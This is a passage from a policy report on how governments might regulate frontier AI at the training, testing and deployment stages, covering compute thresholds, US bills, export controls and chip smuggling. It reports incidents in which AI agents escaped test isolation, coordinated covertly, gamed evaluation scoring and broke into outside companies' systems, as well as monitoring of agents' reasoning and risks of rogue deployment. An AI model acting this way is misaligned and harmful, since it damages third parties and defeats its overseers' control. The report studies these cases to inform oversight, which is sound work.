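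This procedure would have addressed several complaints about the Fable 5 affair. The Secretary would have to state in the order the conditions for ending it, and decide within 14 days on any request to lift it. The order could apply to particular users or uses without restricting the rest of the service. However, courts could review a provisional order only if the company raised a constitutional claim. Section 8 would become the only lawful way for the government to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's June 2026 letter cited a different ground, use by foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could argue that export law still permits such a letter.

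### State law and the November revision

In June 2026, before introducing the bill, Obernolte and Trahan published a much longer discussion draft. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models (training, in this report's terms), while leaving them free to regulate what happens at or after deployment (external operation). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), critics said states would lose authority over the part of the process that matters most for safety.

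The July bill was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would make the federal rules a minimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could keep laws that protect people better. The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state that required reports within a day could keep doing so.

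The revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted new language on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July.

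Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so she will probably have to reintroduce hers in a House with a Democratic majority. Both additions concern what happens inside a company before release, which suggests that interest in Congress is shifting towards that stage.

### Why lawmakers count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends a compute threshold as a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, even though compute is not itself harmful. Research on *scaling laws* has found that models trained with more compute predict text more accurately, and better prediction tends to bring greater ability. A company can estimate the compute before training and calculate it easily afterwards, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing any code. Compute also tracks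 the cost of training, so a threshold spares universities and small firms.

Compute can be measured earlier than any of the alternatives. Tests of dangerous abilities are a better guide to risk, but they need a model to test. The number of users shows how much damage a fault could do, but is known only after release. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute to determine which companies must report and run tests, and using the test results to determine which safeguards each company needs. Pistillo and colleagues similarly describe the compute threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

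The main criticism is that compute is a weak proxy for risk. A huge model may be harmless, while a much smaller one trained on biological data could help somebody make a toxin. Improvements made after the main training run can also raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the compute at which the European presumption begins, could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the American threshold.

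Lawmakers have tried to count computing done outside the main training run. The FRONTIER Act includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a recital of the AI Act adds the computing used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of. If the main run used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, adding 14 per cent would take the total just over the American threshold, but adding 1 per cent would not.

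Their position was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning, so the American bill's method now seems better. Even so, it misses large gains from improvements that need little computing, which a regulator can catch only by testing the model again.

The figures also come from the company that would bear the duties. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but think the details matter little when the largest runs grow fourfold each year. They are right about runs far above the threshold, but a company close to it has some room to choose a method that gives a lower figure. An outside provider's records could expose a false figure, but a developer that owns its data centre keeps those records itself.

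Officials may also need to raise or lower a compute threshold over time. If the compute used in leading training runs grows fourfold a year, it rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 months, so a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP soon covers models that are no longer exceptional. Better training methods may call for a lower threshold, because a dangerous model may then need less compute and fall below the existing one.

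Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the training compute threshold every two years, taking account of more efficient methods and hardware, but could only raise it. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to be as dangerous as today's largest, Congress would have to change the law to cover it. The AI Act is better designed on this point, because the Commission can raise or lower its threshold and can designate individual models below it.

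These faults do less damage if crossing the threshold leads only to a report and some tests. The developer of a harmless model that crosses it spends some staff time unnecessarily. If the same threshold decided whether a company could train a model at all, the mistake could end a useful project, and the case for using such a crude measure would be much weaker.

### Guarding and exporting the weights

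Under a law on training compute, officials learn that a model exists, but the law does little to stop the model from being moved elsewhere. Security duties are meant to prevent that. Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, and the FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to explain how it prevents outsiders from altering or transferring unpublished weights. Auditors would check whether the company follows its plan, and the company would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access.

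A report of stolen model weights may help the next company defend itself, but officials cannot recover the file. Security rules therefore have to prevent the theft, so inspectors must judge locks, networks and staff procedures while nothing appears to be wrong. Inspectors already do this in banking and the nuclear industry. Securing the weights would protect the public even from a model whose dangers nobody had yet discovered, which neither testing its capabilities nor suspending the service can do.

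An export licence covers a transfer the company wants to make. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, with exceptions for companies from the United States and its close allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed the rule without enforcing it. The rule exempted published weights, since anyone could already download them. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer models each time somebody released a better open-weight model.

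Such a control could stop a company from placing its best model in a poorly guarded foreign data centre. It would not directly affect thieves, who would not apply for a licence, or the decision to publish weights within the country. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights could count as a *substantial modification*, which would require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The company would publish the results before the release or at the same time. Officials might therefore not see the assessment until the day the weights became public, when an emergency order could no longer retrieve the copies.

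The case for a decision before release is very strong for open-weight models, because nobody can refuse permission once the weights are published. A rule could require permission only for publishing the weights of models that failed certain tests. None of the laws described here does this.

### Permission to train

The strictest proposals would act earlier still. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House). It would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress set up a federal agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm says the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without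 authorisation, and keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down.

Nobody can be sure that a model meets these criteria until it exists. A ban on release alone would let a company build the model and use it in-house. The pause on development is meant to prevent that, and it makes prohibition the default for a whole industry. If Congress could not agree on the new agency, the pause would continue without a vote to extend it. Supporters may see this as proper caution, since the burden falls on those who want to continue development. But the pause would also stop projects that pose no such danger, unless it defined advanced development much more precisely than by a list of abilities.

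Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a separate bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, according to Crowell & Moring. This ban would be narrower, but officials would still have to predict which training runs would produce such a model.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a less drastic check, that safety cases should precede frontier reinforcement-learning runs. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, which makes it better at acting towards a goal. A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Britain has long required safety cases from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

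Requiring a safety case just before reinforcement learning has an advantage over a permit for the whole project. Reinforcement learning usually begins with a model that has already learned from text, so testers have something to examine. The company could show how capable the model is, how it will isolate the run from outside systems, and what would make it stop the run. But the company writes the safety case and knows far more about the model than any reader. If its own managers also decide whether the case is good enough, this is a form of self-regulation. The safety case becomes a permit to train once a regulator can reject it and keep the run from starting.

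A permit to train is also an authorisation, because the company needs an official's consent before it uses the computing power. The regulator could enforce a refusal through the same chip licences or cloud providers that would enforce an operating authorisation. The two differ mainly in the evidence available when the official decides. Before training, the official can examine the plan, the company's security and a forecast of the model's abilities, but cannot test the model. Before or during external operation, the official can test the finished model and study its record with users, but by then the weights exist and somebody may have copied them.

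The certificate scheme described earlier for rented computing would fall between the two. With a test after every 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an auditor would examine the model four times during a 10²⁶ FLOP run and once at the end. Each test would replace part of the original forecast with a measurement, and a bad result during the run would stop it. The unfinished weights would still need guarding, because a model halted at 80 per cent of its planned training may already have most of the abilities that worried the auditor.

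## At which stage does the risk arise?

Both camps accept that a model gets its abilities in training, but they disagree about whether those abilities can do serious harm before the company releases the model. If they cannot, a government can leave training alone and control the service. If a training run, a test or internal deployment can do serious harm, a permission required only at release comes too late to prevent it.

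Until 2026, the debate over when the risk arises relied mostly on hypothetical cases. That year OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train several research models that it did not intend to release. The training used large numbers of *agents*, copies of a model that each use software tools to work on a task. OpenAI meant many of these agents to have no access to the internet or to one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent left a message for others on a shared internal server on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May.

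One team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the server, and the managers who handled the failure did not know the agents had been using it as a message board. Staff rebuilt the server, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

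The evaluations asked agents to exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden string of data. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. On 11 July they got into the production servers of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, where they ran code on dozens of machines and took credentials and some private data. Over the following week they also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

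An unreleased model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which already had outside users, played a smaller part and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day.

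METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

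OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, and it could redact non-public information, although METR reports no important redactions beyond those it notes. METR's review did not cover the training runs of May and June, so OpenAI's own account is the only detailed evidence about the period that matters most to supporters of training rules.

At least one more case occurred during training. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to a Press Trust of India report that month. OpenAI stopped the run.

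### Tests that were not sealed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of these runs, the earliest in April. Irregular, a testing firm, had supplied the test environments, which had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access.

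Google had a similar experience with Irregular in May. In one test, the made-up target shared its name with a real company, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, which also lists Meta among the companies with earlier incidents involving Irregular.

| Model | What it reached | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One organisation's credentials and several hundred rows of live data | It continued, in all four runs |
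| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that ran its harmful software, and more of one security company's network | It concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal Anthropic research model | One company's internet-facing application | It stopped |
| Google's Gemini, version undisclosed | Three companies' systems | It stopped, according to Google |

Anthropic finds it hopeful that the newest model behaved best in its three cases, but warns that three incidents are too few to establish a pattern. Detection was less encouraging, as the two victims that Anthropic could contact had not noticed anything. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google learned of its cases from Irregular in late July, chose not to publish them, and confirmed them only when The Wall Street Journal asked.

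Supporters of controlling only the service can reply that these incidents all did limited damage and that the tests were unusual. Companies test hacking ability by telling a model to hack with its normal safeguards switched off. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. OpenAI later found that its model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT.

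This is good evidence that a model's behaviour depends heavily on how a company runs it. But it also means the protection covered customers and not the laboratory. A licence for the service would probably require safeguards like ChatGPT's, but only where the public uses the model.

### What each rule would have done in July

Withdrawing OpenAI's permission to serve customers would not have affected the agents, because they were working for OpenAI itself. Requiring permission for each outside action comes closer to covering this case, since the agents were acting on another company's machines. But that scheme only works if the machine's owner can refuse, and an agent that has broken into a server can act without the owner's consent.

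The AI Kill Switch Act has the same limitation. It would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown only after an incident "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). *Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an event identical to the one OpenAI disclosed would not appear to trigger the emergency power. Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, nevertheless cites the laboratories' unauthorised hacks as a reason to pass it this year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). He introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the draft on his website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

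Government lawyers could contest that. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the agents were still working on their test.

The bill also covers only companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The unreleased model earned nothing, and neither did GPT-5.6 in 2025, because it was not yet a product. To cover either model, the government would have to treat all of OpenAI's models as one technology. The Secretary could revise the definitions of covered companies and systems each year, but not the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to remove the exception for tests. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's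 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would extend to internal use, but only against an imminent catastrophe, and the theft of some private data is far less serious than that.

A chip licence would have applied to the machines involved. If OpenAI had told a regulator on 5 July what its staff had seen in May, and the regulator had refused all further weekly licences, about six-sevenths of the chips would have stopped by 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face. This assumes that renewal dates were spread evenly over the week. The refusal would also have stopped all the lawful work on those chips. A company that understood the danger well enough to report it could instead have halted the evaluation that afternoon. Metering would not have revealed the danger, because the meter would have recorded ordinary use by a customer in good standing.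 Hugging Face's announcement could not have prompted a refusal either, because on 16 July nobody outside OpenAI knew whose chips to stop.

The effect of a training permit depends on whether the regulator checks again after the run starts. OpenAI's plan would have described isolated agents without internet access, so an official reading it in April would have had little reason to object. An auditor who tested the model during training would have had a better chance of noticing a problem. OpenAI's later analysis found that agents probed their surroundings and contacted one another more often as one of the model's training runs progressed. Stopping that run in June might have prevented the July attack, which no rule on evaluation could guarantee. However, OpenAI found these trends after the attack, using monitors it had improved by studying it, so an auditor in June might have missed them.

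A rule on network access applies at the stage where a problem inside a laboratory can start to affect people outside it. A legal requirement for an independent check that each test was isolated from the network would probably have prevented the Anthropic and Google incidents, where the connection was open by mistake. It would not have been enough to prevent the OpenAI incident, because the company had tested its isolation and the agents got through using flaws that nobody knew about.

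Such a rule would therefore also need a duty to monitor the agents and stop them. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, but the monitoring is clearly feasible. OpenAI now requires it for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

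This is a default-off rule, but a private one that OpenAI can change. A government could make it binding by letting a company run powerful agents only while an approved monitor is working. That would be an operating authorisation that applies long before any customer uses the model. The Hugging Face case is strong evidence against regulating only the service, but weaker evidence that the state must decide what a company may train.

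### How laws define deployment

Many laws take their timing from product regulation, in which a company finishes developing something and then puts it on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how three laws and one American bill treated internal deployment as of January 2026.

The EU's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for those built solely for scientific research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly mention internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Under the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill, enforcement would begin only when a company released a system externally.

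Internal systems also change constantly because no customers need a stable version. California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal use but don't define which changes need a new disclosure between summaries. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet 46 days before they entered Hugging Face. A quarterly summary covering May might have arrived after the attack, and the company might not have thought the earlier event worth including.

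Kwon and Casper's third gap, the most basic, is that officials usually know only what a company tells them about its internal models. By contrast, the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants with access to live monitoring data.

Even with these gaps closed, the law might still not cover the Hugging Face case. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a working system available inside the company, and distinguish it from development. An experimental model under evaluation is arguably still in development. A law that replaced "release" with "internal or external deployment" could therefore still miss the stage at which all the known break-ins occurred. A duty that applied whenever a model above a certain level of ability runs with tools would be harder to avoid by classifying the model as still in development. European incident reporting already comes close to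 this, since it applies throughout a model's life.

Internal deployment has its own dangers, but the evidence for them is less direct. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge. METR did not think they could have kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. This is a judgement about what agents could do, whereas Hugging Face, an outside company, suffered an actual intrusion.

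### When capability comes from inference

A company can make a finished model more capable by using more computing power for each answer, for example by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts and pick the best. A training-compute threshold does not count this additional computing power.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that nearly every law on advanced AI, in force or in draft, relied on the assumption that ability comes mainly from larger *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. By early 2025, however, leading companies had reportedly found their latest large pretraining runs disappointing. Caputo expected that if companies turned to inference instead, more of them would reach the frontier, by different methods, and officials would find it harder to know which ones to watch. He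 proposed also monitoring data, inference compute and new algorithms.

Researchers disagreed at the time about whether pretraining was reaching a limit. The argument holds even if it was not, because a training-compute threshold becomes less accurate whenever inference adds a lot to what a model can do. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or make repeated attempts. The smaller run would not create a presumption of systemic risk under the European rules, because it uses a tenth of the threshold amount.

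Regulators can count this computing under an operating authorisation, since chips and cloud accounts record use after training as well as during it. But a limit on the total would not have revealed the agents at Hugging Face. If 1,200 agents ran on a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, each producing 50 tokens a second, and each token took two operations per parameter, they would need 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, the useful output of about 330 chips. In five days they would perform less than 0.1 per cent of the computation in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. These figures are assumed, and chips often work less efficiently at inference, but even ten times as many chips would be only 3 per cent of the cluster.

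Metering each task's computing separately would reveal more. OpenAI found that agents using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning were responsible for most of the incident, so a cap on computing per task might have ended their runs before they got far. However, a laboratory that tests a model only under such a cap will not find out what the model can do with far more computing, which a hostile government could give a stolen copy.

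The technology for controlling inference is more developed than the technology for chip licences. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and found that the underlying technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use at a major provider. This does not show that a regulator could rely on them. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed with five and was one grade more cautious about the other two.

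These ratings assume that whoever runs the model cooperates and that its users have low or medium skill, and they do not cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers. None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. *Fine-tuning* (further training of a finished model) can remove controls built into the model, although controls in the surrounding platform may survive. Checking individual requests intrudes on users' privacy more than checking a training run does.

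The need for cooperation limits how much the shift to inference helps the case for service licences. A company can meter its customers and cut off those who misuse a model, but it would have to meter itself when it runs its own agents, and the break-ins of 2026 happened in evaluations that the companies ran or commissioned. Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and inference, because the model spends much of the training run attempting tasks, which is itself inference. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May while they were still in training, both in law and in the company's accounts, so an inference meter that started only after training would have missed them.

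### The data that would settle the question

The published incidents do not show how often such incidents occur. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own evaluations, 21 came from documents that Anthropic published about its models, three from OpenAI's publications, and two from companies that wished to remain anonymous. These counts depend on who looked for incidents and who published them, and METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Public databases do not provide rates either. For example, the machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) gives the cause of Anthropic's incidents but not the number of runs.

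Companies would need to report how many runs they did in training, evaluation, internal deployment and public service, and in how many of those runs a model exceeded, or tried to exceed, its permitted limits. For each case, investigators would need to know which safeguards were on, whether the network was open by mistake, what the model accessed and how long the company took to notice and stop it. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and study the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

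If break-ins almost disappear when companies run the same models with sealed networks and working monitors, governments can probably leave training alone, provided that the permission to operate covers use in laboratories as well as by customers. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction supports this, but only one company measured it, on one evaluation. If newer models keep escaping from sealed and monitored runs, the case for stopping some training runs is much stronger. If most serious damage comes through customers, regulators should focus mainly on the service customers use.

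Showing that a stage is safe would take a lot of data. A company that sees no incident in *n* independent runs can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a million, it would need three million clean runs, 21 times as many as Anthropic reviewed. The calculation also fails if the agents can communicate, because the runs are then no longer independent, as at Hugging Face, where about 700 runs were part of a single attack.

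## How can each kind of rule be evaded, and at what cost?

A rule that targets the right stage can still fail if the regulated company or someone else can evade it. Evaders do not publish what they spend, so most of the costs below are estimates or worked examples.

| Rule | Way round it | What would reveal it | Cost to the evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales | Diverting chips through a third country | Chips missing at an inspection, or on sale where they are banned | Up to twice the normal price, and a risk of prison |
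| Limits on chip sales | Renting chips abroad | The data centre's customer records | The ordinary rent, until November 2026 |
| Registration of large clusters | Training across many small sites | Chip purchases, informers | About three times the normal cost at 10²⁵ FLOP, and up to two years |
| Permission to serve customers | Moving the service abroad | The company's own marketing | New data centres and a lost home market |
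| Permission to serve customers | Buying access through an intermediary | Accounts far busier than their owners' business explains | The intermediary's mark-up |
| Permission to serve customers | Switching to an open-weight model | Often nothing | A model about four months behind |
| Duties above a compute threshold | Under-reporting | Power and cloud records | Little, unless caught |
| Duties above a compute threshold | Staying below it | Tests of the finished model | A weaker model than the leaders have |
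| Controls on weights | Copying abilities from a model's answers | Very large volumes of requests | Fees and a short training run |
| Controls on weights | Theft | Network records, if anyone checks them | The break-in, then the chips to run the model |

### Diverted chips

Smugglers have had four years to respond to American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed in 2023 that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about a tenth of the training capacity that China acquired that year.

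*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a newer estimate covering both 2024 and 2025. Its median for the total by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100), with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and more than six times the imaginary company's cluster. For 2024 alone, the median is 169,000 chips, fairly close to the CNAS figure.

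Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips described as diverted or missing in indictments and news reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It then multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each was likely to handle. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but both methods depend on a small body of press investigations and share a few cases.

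The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is known. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. If every allegation were true, 300,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 at a share of 80 per cent and 3 million at 10 per cent.

Smuggled chips sell for roughly one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. At those prices, a smuggler could lose between a third and a half of all shipments and still break even. This ignores bribes, transport and the risk of prison, but it suggests that seizures alone would have to be very frequent to end the trade. CNAS found that the likely profits from three reported cases, about $140 million, were more than double the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual budget for enforcing export controls.

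Prosecutions have since become more serious. In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging three people with conspiring to send American-assembled AI servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to Epoch AI's account of the case, an intermediary bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth of them to China. By November the government had charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department.

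Licensed exports could give China more computing power than smuggling has. Lau and colleagues report that licensing records released in November by a House committee chairman show the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. If all the approved chips had shipped, they would probably have added more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling.

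### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how long it can take to act on a suspicion. Between its founding in 2023 and late 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 might have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model is also consistent with none having gone there.

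The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation. It had announced no charges against Megaspeed by 17 November 2026, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

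On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia to its Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to buy American technology. One was a Singaporean unit of Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would stop sales of AI chips at all, because it lacked a footnote that usually extends such listings to chips made abroad. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the Bureau of Industry and Security rejected this reading.

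The Bureau seems to be right about the most advanced chips. A separate rule already brings them under American export law wherever they are made, and officials will now refuse Megaspeed a licence by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, and the listing does not disable the chips the company already has. Malaysia's response may matter more, because its government will tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven firms, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

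If renewable chip licences had existed and withstood tampering, they would have disabled any of the 50,000 chips that prohibited users actually held.

### Renting chips abroad

NextShark also reports that Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to Alibaba. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips outside China without breaking American rules, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude such rentals. Renting was cheaper than smuggling for a company that did not mind where the machines were, because the company paid the market rent and broke no law.

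Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the new American rule treats renting access to chips as another form of diversion. The rule counts linked data centres together, so dividing a large contract among several buildings does not avoid the limit.

A Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027, with Nvidia servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, is expected to supply a Chinese technology giant, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, which relays The New York Times. Even at $50,000 a chip, the price in one smuggler's order that CNAS describes, $100 million would buy 2,000 H100s, well over twice the 758 that trigger the rule. The project would therefore need a licence, and the operator could not easily hide such a large building or the contract that pays for it.

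### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also try to avoid detection by using many small groups of chips instead of one large cluster. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, asks whether this would let a well-funded developer train a leading model on hardware the regulator doesn't know about.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator to answer the question. It limits each site to the computing power of 16 H100s, above which a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 would require registration. The sites have ordinary internet connections, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre, and the developer has about two years. The simulator then makes two deductions from the raw computation:

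*effective compute* = *raw compute* × *η* × *χ*

Here *η* is the share of the raw computation left after losses from coordinating distant machines. The second factor, *χ*, accounts for the small memory at each site, which pushes the developer towards a model too small for the amount of training. In the 10²⁵ FLOP case, *η* is 0.37 and *χ* is 0.625, so more than three-quarters of the raw computation is wasted.

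| Threshold | Cheapest hardware that reaches it | Sites | Well-planned central run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (proposed treaty) | $1.6 million | 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (European Union) | $31 million | 34 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | $3.8 billion | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Rahman applies only the first deduction when judging whether a network reaches a threshold. The last column applies both deductions. By that measure, the $3.8 billion network would produce a model only as good as one that a single cluster could train with about a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP, distributed training costs about three times as much as ordinary training.

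These are projections well beyond anything researchers have tried. The largest published run of this type that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of 10²⁶. The main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a much smaller model. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

The two-year timeframe also matters a great deal. Rahman writes that the configurations would still pass the thresholds "by wide margins" in six months, but the table does not support this for the cheapest ones. The $31 million network only just reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, so in six months it would reach about a quarter of that. To pass 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, a developer would need roughly the hardware that Rahman prices at $441 million, which reaches 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years.

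Neither European nor Californian law currently requires a developer to register its clusters, so it would have little reason to do any of this. It could instead train in one building and under-report the run. The paper is a warning about what might follow if governments adopted a strict hardware register.

Rahman also rates six ways to counter distributed training.

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
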